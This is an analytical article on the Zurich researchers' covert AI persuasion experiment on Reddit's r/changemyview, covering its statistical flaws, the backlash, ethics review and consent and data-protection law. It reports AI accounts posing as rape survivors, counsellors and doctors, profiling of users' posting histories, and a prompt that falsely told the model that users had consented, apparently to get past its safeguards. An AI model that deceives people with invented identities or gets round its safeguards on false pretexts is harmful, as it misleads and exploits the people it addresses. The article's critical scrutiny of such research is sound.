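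The human rate also depends heavily on which comments are in the denominator. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, of which 38,165 (1.0%) received a delta from the original poster. Posters answered another 504,550 comments without awarding one, so the success rate among comments they answered was 7.0%. The Zurich researchers used root-level comments, which gives a rate between these two figures. That choice is reasonable because the AI accounts mostly left a single comment in each discussion.

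The Zurich experiment also had no control group of posts without an AI comment, so it could not measure a persuasive effect, and a better human baseline would not fix this. Suppose 100 people post, and 47 of them would have awarded someone a delta anyway. An AI comments on every post and receives 17 deltas. If all 17 came from those 47 people, the AI changed no minds that would not have changed without it. If all 17 came from the other 53, its effect was 17 percentage points. The delta rate is the same in both cases. The researchers could have distinguished them by leaving a random share of posts alone and comparing how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone. This would have needed a larger sample but exposed fewer people to covert persuasion for each post studied.

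### Deleted posts and competing totals

The analysis excluded more than half of the posts, 583 of 1,061, because they had been deleted. Posters can delete their own posts, and moderators can remove posts that break the forum's rules, including the one that requires posters to come back and answer. A poster who never comes back awards no deltas, so excluding abandoned posts raises the AI's delta rate without making the AI any more persuasive. For example, if 50 of 100 posters abandon their discussions and 8 of the other 50 award the AI a delta, the rate is 8% of all posts but 16% of those that remain.

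Munger calls this post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select cases by something that happened after the treatment and may have resulted from it. For example, a poster embarrassed by a strong reply might delete the whole discussion. If one kind of reply caused more deletions than another, the bias would also affect the comparison among the AI conditions. The abstract does not give the number of deletions in each condition. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers have permanently stopped using the data, so those figures will probably never appear. The published confidence intervals are about as wide as 159 posts per condition would produce, so the conditions probably lost similar numbers of posts, though not necessarily the same kinds.

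Munger suggests that this bias could account for the entire effect. Assuming the three conditions were the same size, their rates average 14.6%, or about 70 deltas from 478 posts. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%. That is more than twice the human baseline of 2.7%, so the missing posts alone cannot explain the gap. They could, however, shrink it from a factor of about five to about two and a half, and the advantage of replying early could explain much of a gap that size.

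The researchers later gave different totals in public. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts had posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, which is about half the average in the abstract.

| What the rate covers | Deltas | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, posts that survived | about 70 | 478 posts | 15% |
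| AI, all posts in the abstract, if deleted posts produced no deltas | about 70 | 1,061 posts | 7% |
| AI, all comments | 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% |
| Humans, root-level comments | not reported | not reported | 2.7% |
| Humans, all comments on social and political posts | 38,165 | 3,690,687 comments | 1.0% |
| Humans, comments that the poster answered | 38,165 | 542,715 comments | 7.0% |

The 7% and 7.7% figures for the AI measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. The first rests on the assumption that deleted posts produced no deltas, while the second includes every comment and every delta, including any from deleted posts and perhaps some from users other than the original poster. The second also covers more discussions. The experiment was still running when the researchers wrote the abstract, so some of the extra comments were probably posted later. Others may come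 from posts that the researchers discarded for other reasons, or from before a change of method. According to the moderators, the researchers switched during the experiment from arguments based on values to personalized and fine-tuned ones.

Reddit's spam filters may have lowered the 7.7% rate. According to a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata, the filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding those accounts' comments from other users. Hidden comments could not persuade anyone, so they would lower the rate if the researchers included them in the 1,783.

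Based on both sets of totals, the true rate for the 1,061 posts reported in the abstract, including deleted ones, was probably between about 7% and 13%. The upper end is the rate if all 137 deltas came from those posts (12.9%). The range assumes that the three conditions were of equal size and that the 137 deltas include the roughly 70 in the analysis.

The percentile claims are less reliable. For every user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, the researchers calculated the share of comments that had won a delta. They defined expert users as those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Personalized replies ranked above 99% of users and 98% of expert users. The abstract describes this as close to levels that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Munger calls the comparison meaningless because it ignores differences in effort and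 truthfulness.

The community-style rate of 9% was only at the 88th percentile among all users and the 75th among experts. If no deleted post produced a delta, the personalized and generic rates fall to about 8%, which would put both below those percentiles. The claim to have beaten 99% of users therefore depends on whether the researchers also excluded deleted posts when they calculated the users' rates, which they do not state in the abstract.

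### What a delta shows about a change of mind

A delta marks any acknowledged change of view, even a partial one. The Next Web (2019) describes a poster who awarded a delta in a discussion of obesity and eating disorders while explaining that the argument addressed only a small part of their thinking. A delta rate of 17% cannot be compared with a shift of 17 points on an agreement scale, because each poster who awarded a delta might have moved by 2 points or by 60.

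Deltas are also public, and users treat them as an honour. A poster may award one out of politeness, or to show the open-mindedness that the rules require. Others may change their minds without saying so. The Zurich researchers did not ask posters privately what they thought, at the time or later. When researchers followed up with paid volunteers in other experiments, much of the initial change in their views had faded within weeks or months.

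Some evidence suggests that deltas reflect more than politeness. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared the political and social subreddits in which people commented during the year before and the year after their post. People who had awarded a delta were more likely to leave or join certain communities. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to abandon r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Deltas probably mean something, but this is a correlation, and people whose politics were already shifting may be more likely both to award deltas and to move between forums.

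Even if the experiment had measured opinion change perfectly, its results would apply only to an unusual group of people. Everyone who posts on r/changemyview has asked strangers to argue with them, which is why the researchers described the setting as an ethical one for testing persuasion. A campaign aimed at people who have not invited an argument would probably do worse. The forum's users are also heavy users of Reddit. In Petruzzellis and colleagues' data, they had commented in an average of 107 subreddits, compared with 46 for users of the general question-and-answer forum r/AskReddit. The experiment also measured only the original posters, so it does not show how the comments affected the many people who read them without replying.

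The researchers report that no user raised concerns during the experiment that an AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence of successful concealment than it seems, because users who suspected an AI may have kept quiet, thinking an accusation would break the forum's rules. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent people from discussing the fake accounts in that thread.

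### Invented identities

Many of the AI's comments included a false personal history. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the AI claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a domestic violence shelter worker. The Decoder also found AI accounts posing as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

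The invented identities make it hard to tell why the comments won deltas. A poster who concedes to a self-described rape survivor in a discussion about sexual violence may be responding to the argument or deferring to the commenter's apparent experience. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, but their result concerned factual claims, and personal testimony may work differently because readers can't look it up. Human commenters can invent experiences too, since Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, and nobody knows how often they do. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign posts to receive replies with or without a claimed identity. The Zurich results are therefore more informative about what a dishonest persuader could achieve than about whether AI argues better than people.

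*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common these claims were. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, from 33 accounts and 1,515 discussions, after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label two kinds of identity content. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity for itself in 42.9% of comments (identity adoption) and referred to the other person's characteristics in 46.1% (identity targeting). At least one of the two appeared in 67.2% of comments.

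The AI probably invented identities even when it knew nothing about the person it was addressing, although The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalized condition. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI adopted an identity in 657 of the released comments. The comments are not labeled by condition, but if each condition produced about a third of them, only about 511 were personalized. The comparison between personalized and generic replies therefore does not isolate the effect of false identities.

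The 67.2% figure does not reliably measure the share of comments that lied about identity or exploited someone's profile. The paper's examples of targeting include references to "teenagers" in a discussion of mental health diagnoses and to "American tourists" in one about the US and Europe. These are groups under discussion, which the AI could mention without knowing anything about the poster, so the targeting figure probably overstates how often it tailored its arguments. But the model labelled 64.7% of comments as appealing to first-hand experience, which an AI does not have. By that measure, false testimony was more common than the 42.9% figure for adopted identities suggests.

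Jaidka and Ahmed checked 50 positive and 50 negative examples of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. They also labelled cues that might trigger eight biases in reasoning. Cues for the availability heuristic, or treating a vivid case as evidence that something is widespread, were the most common, appearing in 43.8% of comments. The paper's summary highlights confirmation bias, but cues for it appeared in only 24.4% of comments, making it the fifth most common. Two people checked the bias labels and largely agreed with them. However, the researchers had revised their instructions using the same examples, so they warn that the accuracy figures are an upper bound.

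Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the AI argued very differently from human commenters. It cited outside sources in 74.8% of comments and expressed disagreement in 93.3%, whereas most human counterarguments in earlier research on the forum made no claim to authority. The human figures come from other papers, which covered different discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that they still need to compare AI and human comments from the same threads. Part of the difference could reflect subject matter or comment length, since a 226-word comment has more room for a citation than a two-line reply. They examined only the text and did not test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas than the rest. Researchers could look for such a pattern by matching the released comments to their deltas, but the identities might not explain it, because the AI may have claimed them more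 often on subjects where posters were already easier or harder to persuade.

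## The backlash against the Zurich experiment

Users of r/changemyview learned about the experiment from the forum's moderators on 26 April 2025, weeks after the researchers had finished collecting data. By then, the researchers had refused a private request not to publish, and the university had told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within three days of the announcement, the researchers gave up on publishing.

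### From a private message to a public dispute

The researchers first contacted the moderators in March. They described their message as a disclosure step in a study that the university's ethics reviewers had approved, and they supplied draft results and a list of the accounts they had used. The moderators' post, preserved in the AI Incident Database, quotes part of the message. In it, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it.

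According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers also told the moderators who they were and asked to debrief the forum's users. One moderator said the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators asked them to apologize and not to publish, but the researchers refused.

The moderators then complained to the university. They asked it to apologize publicly, advise against publication, review how the study had been approved, and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with a forum's users. The chair of the faculty's ethics committee replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the chair added that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and that the university considered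 the insights too important, and the risks too small, to justify suppressing them.

On Saturday 26 April, the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the experiment. They withheld the researchers' names at their request and left the surviving AI comments in place so that users could read them in context. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Lee said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team.

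A day later, the university confirmed the warning and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes what the researchers later called their "full and deeply felt apology". By then, one of them had written to Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who studies AI-written disinformation, saying the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

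### What became of the investigations

In April 2025, the university promised to investigate the incident in detail and review how its committee had assessed the study. No findings appear to be public. It is also unclear what Reddit demanded, whether anyone complied, and whether the company went to court.

The canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that media reports pointed to possible violations, particularly in the profiling of users. The commissioner's office had not opened a formal investigation because it did not know whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. No later case appears to be public. None of the article headings in the commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, mentions Reddit or the university.

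The university's own account leaves it unclear who was responsible. It said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. It therefore held the researchers responsible for both the experiment and any publication. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, which would mean little to someone who had already left. The principal investigator and the lead researcher may have been different people, but both are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell.

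Reddit also faced criticism. It had acted against 21 of the 34 accounts during the experiment, but it banned the other 13 only after the moderators went public. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* asks why the company waited and objects that volunteers had to protect the forum. Lee answered that Reddit had not known about the experiment. That is plausible, since a spam filter can flag an account without revealing who runs it or why. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the company has since increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

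### What the moderators objected to

The moderators' most basic complaint was that nobody had asked their permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data and help, especially when they explained their plans beforehand, and he or she pointed to a list of earlier studies. The Zurich team, however, kept its plans secret and manipulated users instead of observing them. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so asking would probably have ended the study on r/changemyview. That may explain why the researchers didn't ask, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to seek consent.

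The same moderator argued that the accounts broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, because the AI posed as a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault. That rule might cover only the impersonation of real people, but the forum's ban on undisclosed AI clearly applied, and the researchers admitted breaking it.

The personas caused much of the anger. Besides the rape survivor, the moderators listed a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. They also cited a comment accusing members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the AI misrepresented the marginalized groups it impersonated. People in those groups could be harmed without visiting the forum if readers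 took invented testimony as evidence of what they think.

The researchers replied that a team member had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position. The reviewer must have defined harm narrowly, because The Atlantic found AI comments arguing that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 9/11 attacks had some merit. Its reporter read dozens of the comments, though, and thought most of them reasonable.

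The moderators also objected that the researchers had targeted people in personal ways they had not signed up for. The prompt, which 404 Media reproduces, told a language model to act as an expert investigator and search a user's posting history for clues, including regional slang, local sports teams, non-English phrases and the political forums the user visited. The model inferred personal details from these clues, which were then used to personalize the replies. Reddit posts are public, but a user who mentions a football team in one discussion and a college course in another has not published a profile that combines them.

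In the same prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They probably added this to get around safeguards that might have made the model refuse the task. If so, they knew the request might look improper.

Finally, the moderators said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. How serious this charge is depends on what the committee had approved and what its rules allowed researchers to change.

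### What the ethics committee had advised

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024. The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in value-based political discourse, and the only one that used AI bots. The Atlantic reports that the committee received notice of the study only in spring 2025, but the approval number the researchers cited, 24.04.01, fits April 2024.

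The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that researchers are responsible for carrying out their own projects. According to The Atlantic, the committee cannot reject a study that falls short of its standards.

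The advice about informing participants left some room for interpretation, because the researchers could argue that telling people beforehand was not possible. They had no such room with the advice about the platform's rules, which would have required them to label their comments on r/changemyview as AI-generated. With labels, the experiment would no longer have tested covert persuasion. The researchers told users that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach. This was at best incomplete, since they had gone against a recommendation that ruled out the study as they ran it.

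The switch to personalized arguments is harder to judge. The researchers told the moderators that they had relied on a provision for group applications, which lets a committee review several studies before the details of each are settled. The moderators thought this provision was open to abuse. According to the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, a group application can cover up to four years of research, and the committee expects plans to change in that time. Researchers must check for themselves whether a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they must apply again only if it does.

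If the same rule applied in 2024, the researchers could have changed their method without telling the committee and still have followed its procedure. Whether they did depends on the checklist's questions and their original answers. Either way, the researchers themselves decided whether they needed a new review, and they had the strongest interest in avoiding one.

After the scandal, the committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Synopsis, a Swiss press digest, reports that the university would also make "firmer recommendations", which suggests that they would still not be binding. The applicants' guide, dated five months after these promises, in September 2025, still allows group applications. It does not mention consulting online communities, although the committee may have added that requirement to its separate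 checklist.

### Secrecy, necessity and risk

The researchers defended the secrecy as essential. In comments quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they argued that earlier studies had taken place in highly artificial settings, often with paid participants. They wrote that people who have consented to a study cannot show how they would behave if a malicious actor tried to persuade them without their suspecting it.

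This is a real limitation of the consent-based experiments, and the moderators did not directly address it. They replied that researchers had already studied AI manipulation extensively, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. But researchers cannot learn from an archived discussion how a poster would have responded to a comment that nobody posted. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, made a better case that the experiment was unnecessary, telling The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. If the Zurich experiment could only confirm this finding, there was little justification for deceiving users. An estimate of how large the effect is among people who suspect nothing would have been new, but the experiment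 could not provide one because it had no control group.

Some critics accepted that research may involve deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that a study's high social value can justify deception, but that informed consent underpins respect for people and their autonomy. Kerasidou also thought the researchers should have engaged with the community when planning the project. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, objected less to the deception than to the researchers deliberately breaking rules on which the community had built its trust. Sprumont also called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" and argued that bad science is unethical. This is a strong objection to a defence based on social value, because an experiment has little social value if it cannot answer its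 question.

The parties also disagreed about the risk. The university considered it minimal, including the risk of trauma. The researchers pointed out that their 13 remaining accounts posted only about 10 to 15 of the forum's average of 7,000 comments a day, or roughly 0.2%. That share helps show how much the AI changed the forum as a whole, but it is little help in judging the risk to an individual. A person who discloses an assault to an AI posing as a fellow survivor is no better off because humans wrote thousands of other comments that day.

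Casey Fiesler, who studies online ethics at the University of Colorado, wrote in a post quoted by Retraction Watch that manipulating people by deception and without consent is not low risk, and that the users' reactions showed harm had occurred. The bioethicist Samia Hurst also said that the trauma persona probably ruled out a low-risk classification, in an interview for Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The angry comments are evidence of distress, but they come from people who chose to write them and do not show how common or lasting the distress was. The university gave the moderators no better evidence for calling the risk minimal.

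### Harm to the forum

Even if it harmed no individual, the experiment could have damaged the forum by making its users trust each other less. People go to r/changemyview to test their views against other people's, and they have little reason to write a careful reply if they suspect a machine will read it. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to humans.

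One of the moderators, Logan MacGregor, had joined the forum after leaving most other social media because of its hostility, and described it to The Washington Post as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". MacGregor felt violated by the experiment but believed the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI. In 2012, Facebook had altered users' news feeds for a week to see whether more positive or negative posts affected what they wrote. Fiesler said people had been upset by that experiment too, but the Reddit one felt much more personal.

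This kind of harm is difficult to address through individual consent. Even if every original poster had agreed to receive covert AI replies, thousands of other people would still have read and answered those replies, and later learned that some of the forum's members were invented. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that research ethics has focused on individuals and may also need to consider collective norms. They suggest that future guidelines could include consulting communities, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation in forums meant for deliberation.

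A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's first report took the opposite view, that users' trust had been misplaced from the start and the experiment merely exposed this. The argument has some merit, because the forum had no reliable way to detect AI comments and other people may already have been posting them. But the researchers could have warned the moderators about this weakness without deceiving anyone, instead of exploiting it for four months. How much trust the forum lost is unknown. Critics were writing within days of the announcement, too early to tell whether people were posting less or awarding fewer deltas.

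The Coalition for Independent Technology Research was also concerned about trust in science. It warned that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest while continuing to experiment on their own users. On this view, other researchers may lose access to platforms because of the Zurich experiment.

### Whether anyone should use the results

The moderators wanted the results to remain unpublished even if they were sound. They argued that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities, and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty for the intrusion. Academic careers depend on publications, so the prospect of losing one gives researchers a much stronger reason to ask permission first than a formal warning to an anonymous investigator does.

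However, withholding the paper did not stop its main claim from spreading, because the draft had already circulated. Four months later, Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, was still reporting that the AI had been three to six times as successful as humans. Withholding the paper did prevent readers from checking that claim against a full paper and its data, which The Atlantic called "its own sort of shame". Publishing an account with the missing figures might have weakened the claim more than withholding the paper did.

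The argument for using the results is that the experiment resembled real misuse more closely than an ethical study could. Linch makes this argument, and the researchers made a similar one when they compared their accounts with those of bad actors. Someone running an influence campaign would not ask for consent, and might well pose as a rape survivor if that seemed likely to work.

An experiment's resemblance to misuse is only a limited justification for it, though. Defrauding people would make a study of fraud more realistic, but that realism would not excuse it. The Zurich experiment also differed from a typical influence campaign in at least one important way, since everyone it targeted had asked to hear opposing arguments. And realism cannot make up for the lack of a control group or the exclusion of more than half the posts. The results are better evidence that covert AI accounts can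 operate on a forum for months and receive deltas than of how many minds they change.

The moderators' argument is a stronger reason not to reward the people who ran the experiment than to stop others from learning from it, particularly if the community agrees. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed comments that the moderators had released, and they stress that their work neither repeats nor extends the original intervention. Their analysis gives the Zurich team no publication, but it could still weaken the deterrent a little if future researchers come to expect that data collected without permission will eventually be useful to someone.

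## What consent and deception rules allow

Most rules on research with people let researchers hide something from participants if the risk is low and the study could not work otherwise. The rules differ in who must follow them and whether anyone can stop a researcher who breaks them. The Zurich experiment did not need ethical review under Swiss law, which makes review compulsory for medical research but leaves the review of most social science to universities.

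### The US Common Rule

American federal departments share a set of regulations called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services sets out the current version in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule covers research that a participating department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. It doesn't apply to a privately funded study unless another law or the university's own policy requires it.

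Researchers who analyse publicly available posts are exempt. Researchers who reply to a stranger and study the response are not, because the definition of a human subject includes anyone from whom they obtain information by communicating with them or altering their surroundings. They must normally get informed consent first, which includes explaining the purpose of the study. An institutional review board (IRB) can waive consent if it finds and documents that:

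- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- people will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. A persuasion study can often meet this condition, since people come across arguments every day. The condition about rights is harder to interpret. If losing the chance to refuse always counted as an adverse effect on someone's rights, no board could ever waive consent, so the condition must refer to some further loss, such as exposure of a person's private views.

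A board can also approve a consent form that omits particular details, such as the true purpose, but researchers must still give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. Someone invited to talk to a chatbot might well want to know that it will try to change their vote. The board can remove this requirement by waiving consent entirely.

Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" covers brief, harmless and painless studies of adults who have agreed in advance to take part. The intervention must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, researchers must have no reason to expect people to find it offensive or embarrassing, and the study must meet privacy conditions. If researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand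 to be unaware of it or misled about it. The users of r/changemyview had not agreed to take part, so an American version of the Zurich experiment would have needed a waiver.

An American board would also have had more power than the committee in Zurich. Under the Common Rule, a board can reject a study, and researchers need its approval before changing their methods, except to remove an immediate hazard. The Zurich team would therefore have needed the board's approval to switch to personalized arguments. The Common Rule offers less protection to the forum as a whole, because a board weighs risks to research subjects and need not consider whether thousands of other readers will stop trusting each other.

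### Why the Zurich committee could only advise

Switzerland's main law in this area is the Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Research involving Human Beings* (2011), usually called the Human Research Act. It applies to research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Lawbrary's copy of the 2023 text has the same scope. A study of whether people change their minds about rent control concerns neither subject, even if it distresses the participants.

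The limit reflects the Swiss constitution. Article 118b, reproduced in swissrights.ch's *FCSC Art. 118b* (2024), requires the federal government to legislate where necessary to protect people's dignity and privacy while preserving the freedom to conduct research. It requires informed consent specifically for biological and medical research.

A cantonal ethics commission must approve studies covered by the Act before they begin. Researchers may give participants incomplete information about individual aspects of a project if the method makes this essential and the risks and burdens are minimal. They must then inform participants as soon as possible, and can use their data only if the participants agree. This requirement for agreement is stricter than the Common Rule, which does not require researchers to ask permission to keep data after a debriefing. The provision would be a poor fit for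 the Zurich experiment, because the researchers concealed the whole experiment rather than individual aspects of it.

The University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings* states that the law does not require an ethical review for research outside the Act. The university's *Legal and ethical guidelines* calls approval "highly recommended". A funder or journal may insist on approval, and researchers may seek it for their own protection.

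The University of Zurich had nevertheless recognized the risks of such research years earlier. Its *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) lists experimental set-ups that can harm participants even when the Act does not apply, including studying people who do not know they are in an experiment and deliberately deceiving them. The policy also provides for negative rulings, after which researchers can redesign a project and apply again. This seems to conflict with The Atlantic's report that the committee could not reject a study. Probably the committee could give a negative opinion but could not legally stop anyone from going ahead. Its influence would then come mainly from journals that refuse to publish work without approval, which affects researchers only after the experiment is over.

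### What the professional codes add

Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* include the research standards from the American Psychological Association (APA) code of ethics for its members. Standard 8.05 lets psychologists skip consent for certain kinds of low-risk research, such as anonymous questionnaires and naturalistic observation, or where the law or institutional regulations otherwise permit it. Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. If psychologists expect a study to cause severe emotional distress, they may not deceive people about it. They must explain any deception by the end of data collection and let people withdraw their data.

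The Zurich researchers missed that deadline, since users learned of the experiment weeks after data collection ended. It is not known whether the code bound any of the researchers. The APA is revising the code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the current draft at the APA's August 2026 convention.

The American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted its own rules, *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, in 2020. In the proposed text, the general obligation to seek consent extends to "other parties directly affected by the research process", which could include the people who read and answered the AI's comments. According to the journal editors' article *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants*, scholars should disclose and explain any deception, justify any departure from the principles, and report likely effects on broader political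 processes.

APSA relies on openness and does not intend its principles as tools for issuing sanctions. But its *Research ethics and transparency* asks authors submitting to one of its journals to discuss consent and deception even if a review board found their study exempt. APSA also distinguishes hiding a study's purpose from giving participants false information about the world. Barnfield (2023) notes in *Misinformation in Experimental Political Science* that APSA has cautioned against giving false information. The Zurich experiment involved both kinds of deception, because an invented account of mistreatment in a foreign hospital conceals the speaker's identity and gives readers false evidence about hospitals.

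The Association of Internet Researchers offers guidance on making decisions instead of a list of permitted methods. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, its guidelines discuss the difficulty of obtaining consent online and urge researchers to reduce harm at each stage, from choosing their questions to storing and publishing the data. This suits research on public posts, where asking thousands of people for consent may be impractical, but it leaves unclear whether researchers may deceive people.

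### Inferring people's politics and ethnicity

Even if an ethics committee waives consent to take part in a study, data protection law still applies to the information researchers collect. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, ethnic origin or religious beliefs. Exceptions apply if, for example, the person explicitly consents or has "manifestly made public" the information, or if EU or national law authorizes the processing for scientific research with suitable safeguards.

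That last exception might cover a Reddit user who openly writes that they are a conservative, but it is much less likely to cover one whose politics a language model has guessed from comments about guns, taxes and a local football team. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that the special protection extends to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. Researchers therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by arguing that no single comment they used was sensitive.

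Under Article 14 of the GDPR, researchers who obtain a person's data from another source don't have to notify that person if doing so would seriously impair the research, provided they take steps to protect the person's interests. This can justify waiting to tell people about the processing, but researchers still need a lawful basis for the profiling itself.

The GDPR can apply to organizations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, so it may have covered some of the Zurich team's profiling. Swiss law also applies. The University of Zurich's policy requires researchers handling personal data to follow the canton's Information and Data Protection Act, which at the time of the experiment gave special protection to political views, ethnic origin and personality profiles. Because the canton's law governs public bodies and federal law governs private individuals, it mattered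 to the data protection commissioner whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

Under the university's policy, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person, and replacing a name with a pseudonym is generally not enough. A Reddit username combined with an inferred age, ethnicity and location could identify someone, particularly in a small town.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits and exempts

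Two provisions of the EU AI Act bear directly on covert persuasion. One is Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

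Most persuasion experiments would not meet all these conditions. A chatbot that hides its purpose and shifts someone's view on pensions policy by five points may be deceptive, but it is unlikely to cause significant harm. One that poses as a doctor and talks a patient out of treatment is much closer to what the ban covers. The ban took effect during the last weeks of the Zurich experiment, whose invented trauma counsellor raises more serious questions than its arguments about housing costs.

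Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty did not yet apply when the Zurich accounts were active. It also does not require disclosure of persuasion, so a chatbot can identify itself as an AI without revealing which side it has been told to argue for. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a warning about persuasion roughly halved attitude change, so the Act leaves out the disclosure that probably matters more.

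Researchers may fall outside both provisions. The Act contains two research exclusions, and only one of them has an exception for real-world testing:

| Exclusion | What it covers | Testing in real-world conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | No separate exception |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service | Not excluded, so the Act can apply |

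A company testing an unfinished chatbot on the public can't use Article 2(8) to avoid the Act. A university that builds a bot purely for an experiment has a stronger claim to exemption under Article 2(6), even if it uses the bot outside a laboratory. But most such bots, including the Zurich ones, run on commercial models developed for general use, and the Act's preamble states that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. The text doesn't make clear whether a research team's own software, wrapped around a commercial model, counts as a separate system developed solely for science. Neither exclusion affects data protection law, and according to the preamble, all research should follow recognized ethical standards.

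### The precedent of Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over consent in online experiments began with *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For a week in January 2012, Facebook randomly hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in what those users wrote.

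The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words per ten thousand they wrote, and those who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words. Word counts are also an uncertain measure of feelings, because someone who sees gloomy posts may write less cheerfully to be tactful.

The paper argued that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy to open their accounts. But the policy did not describe the study, its risks or a way to decline, all of which the Common Rule normally requires for informed consent. Forbes reported in 2014 that the policy did not mention research at the time of the experiment.

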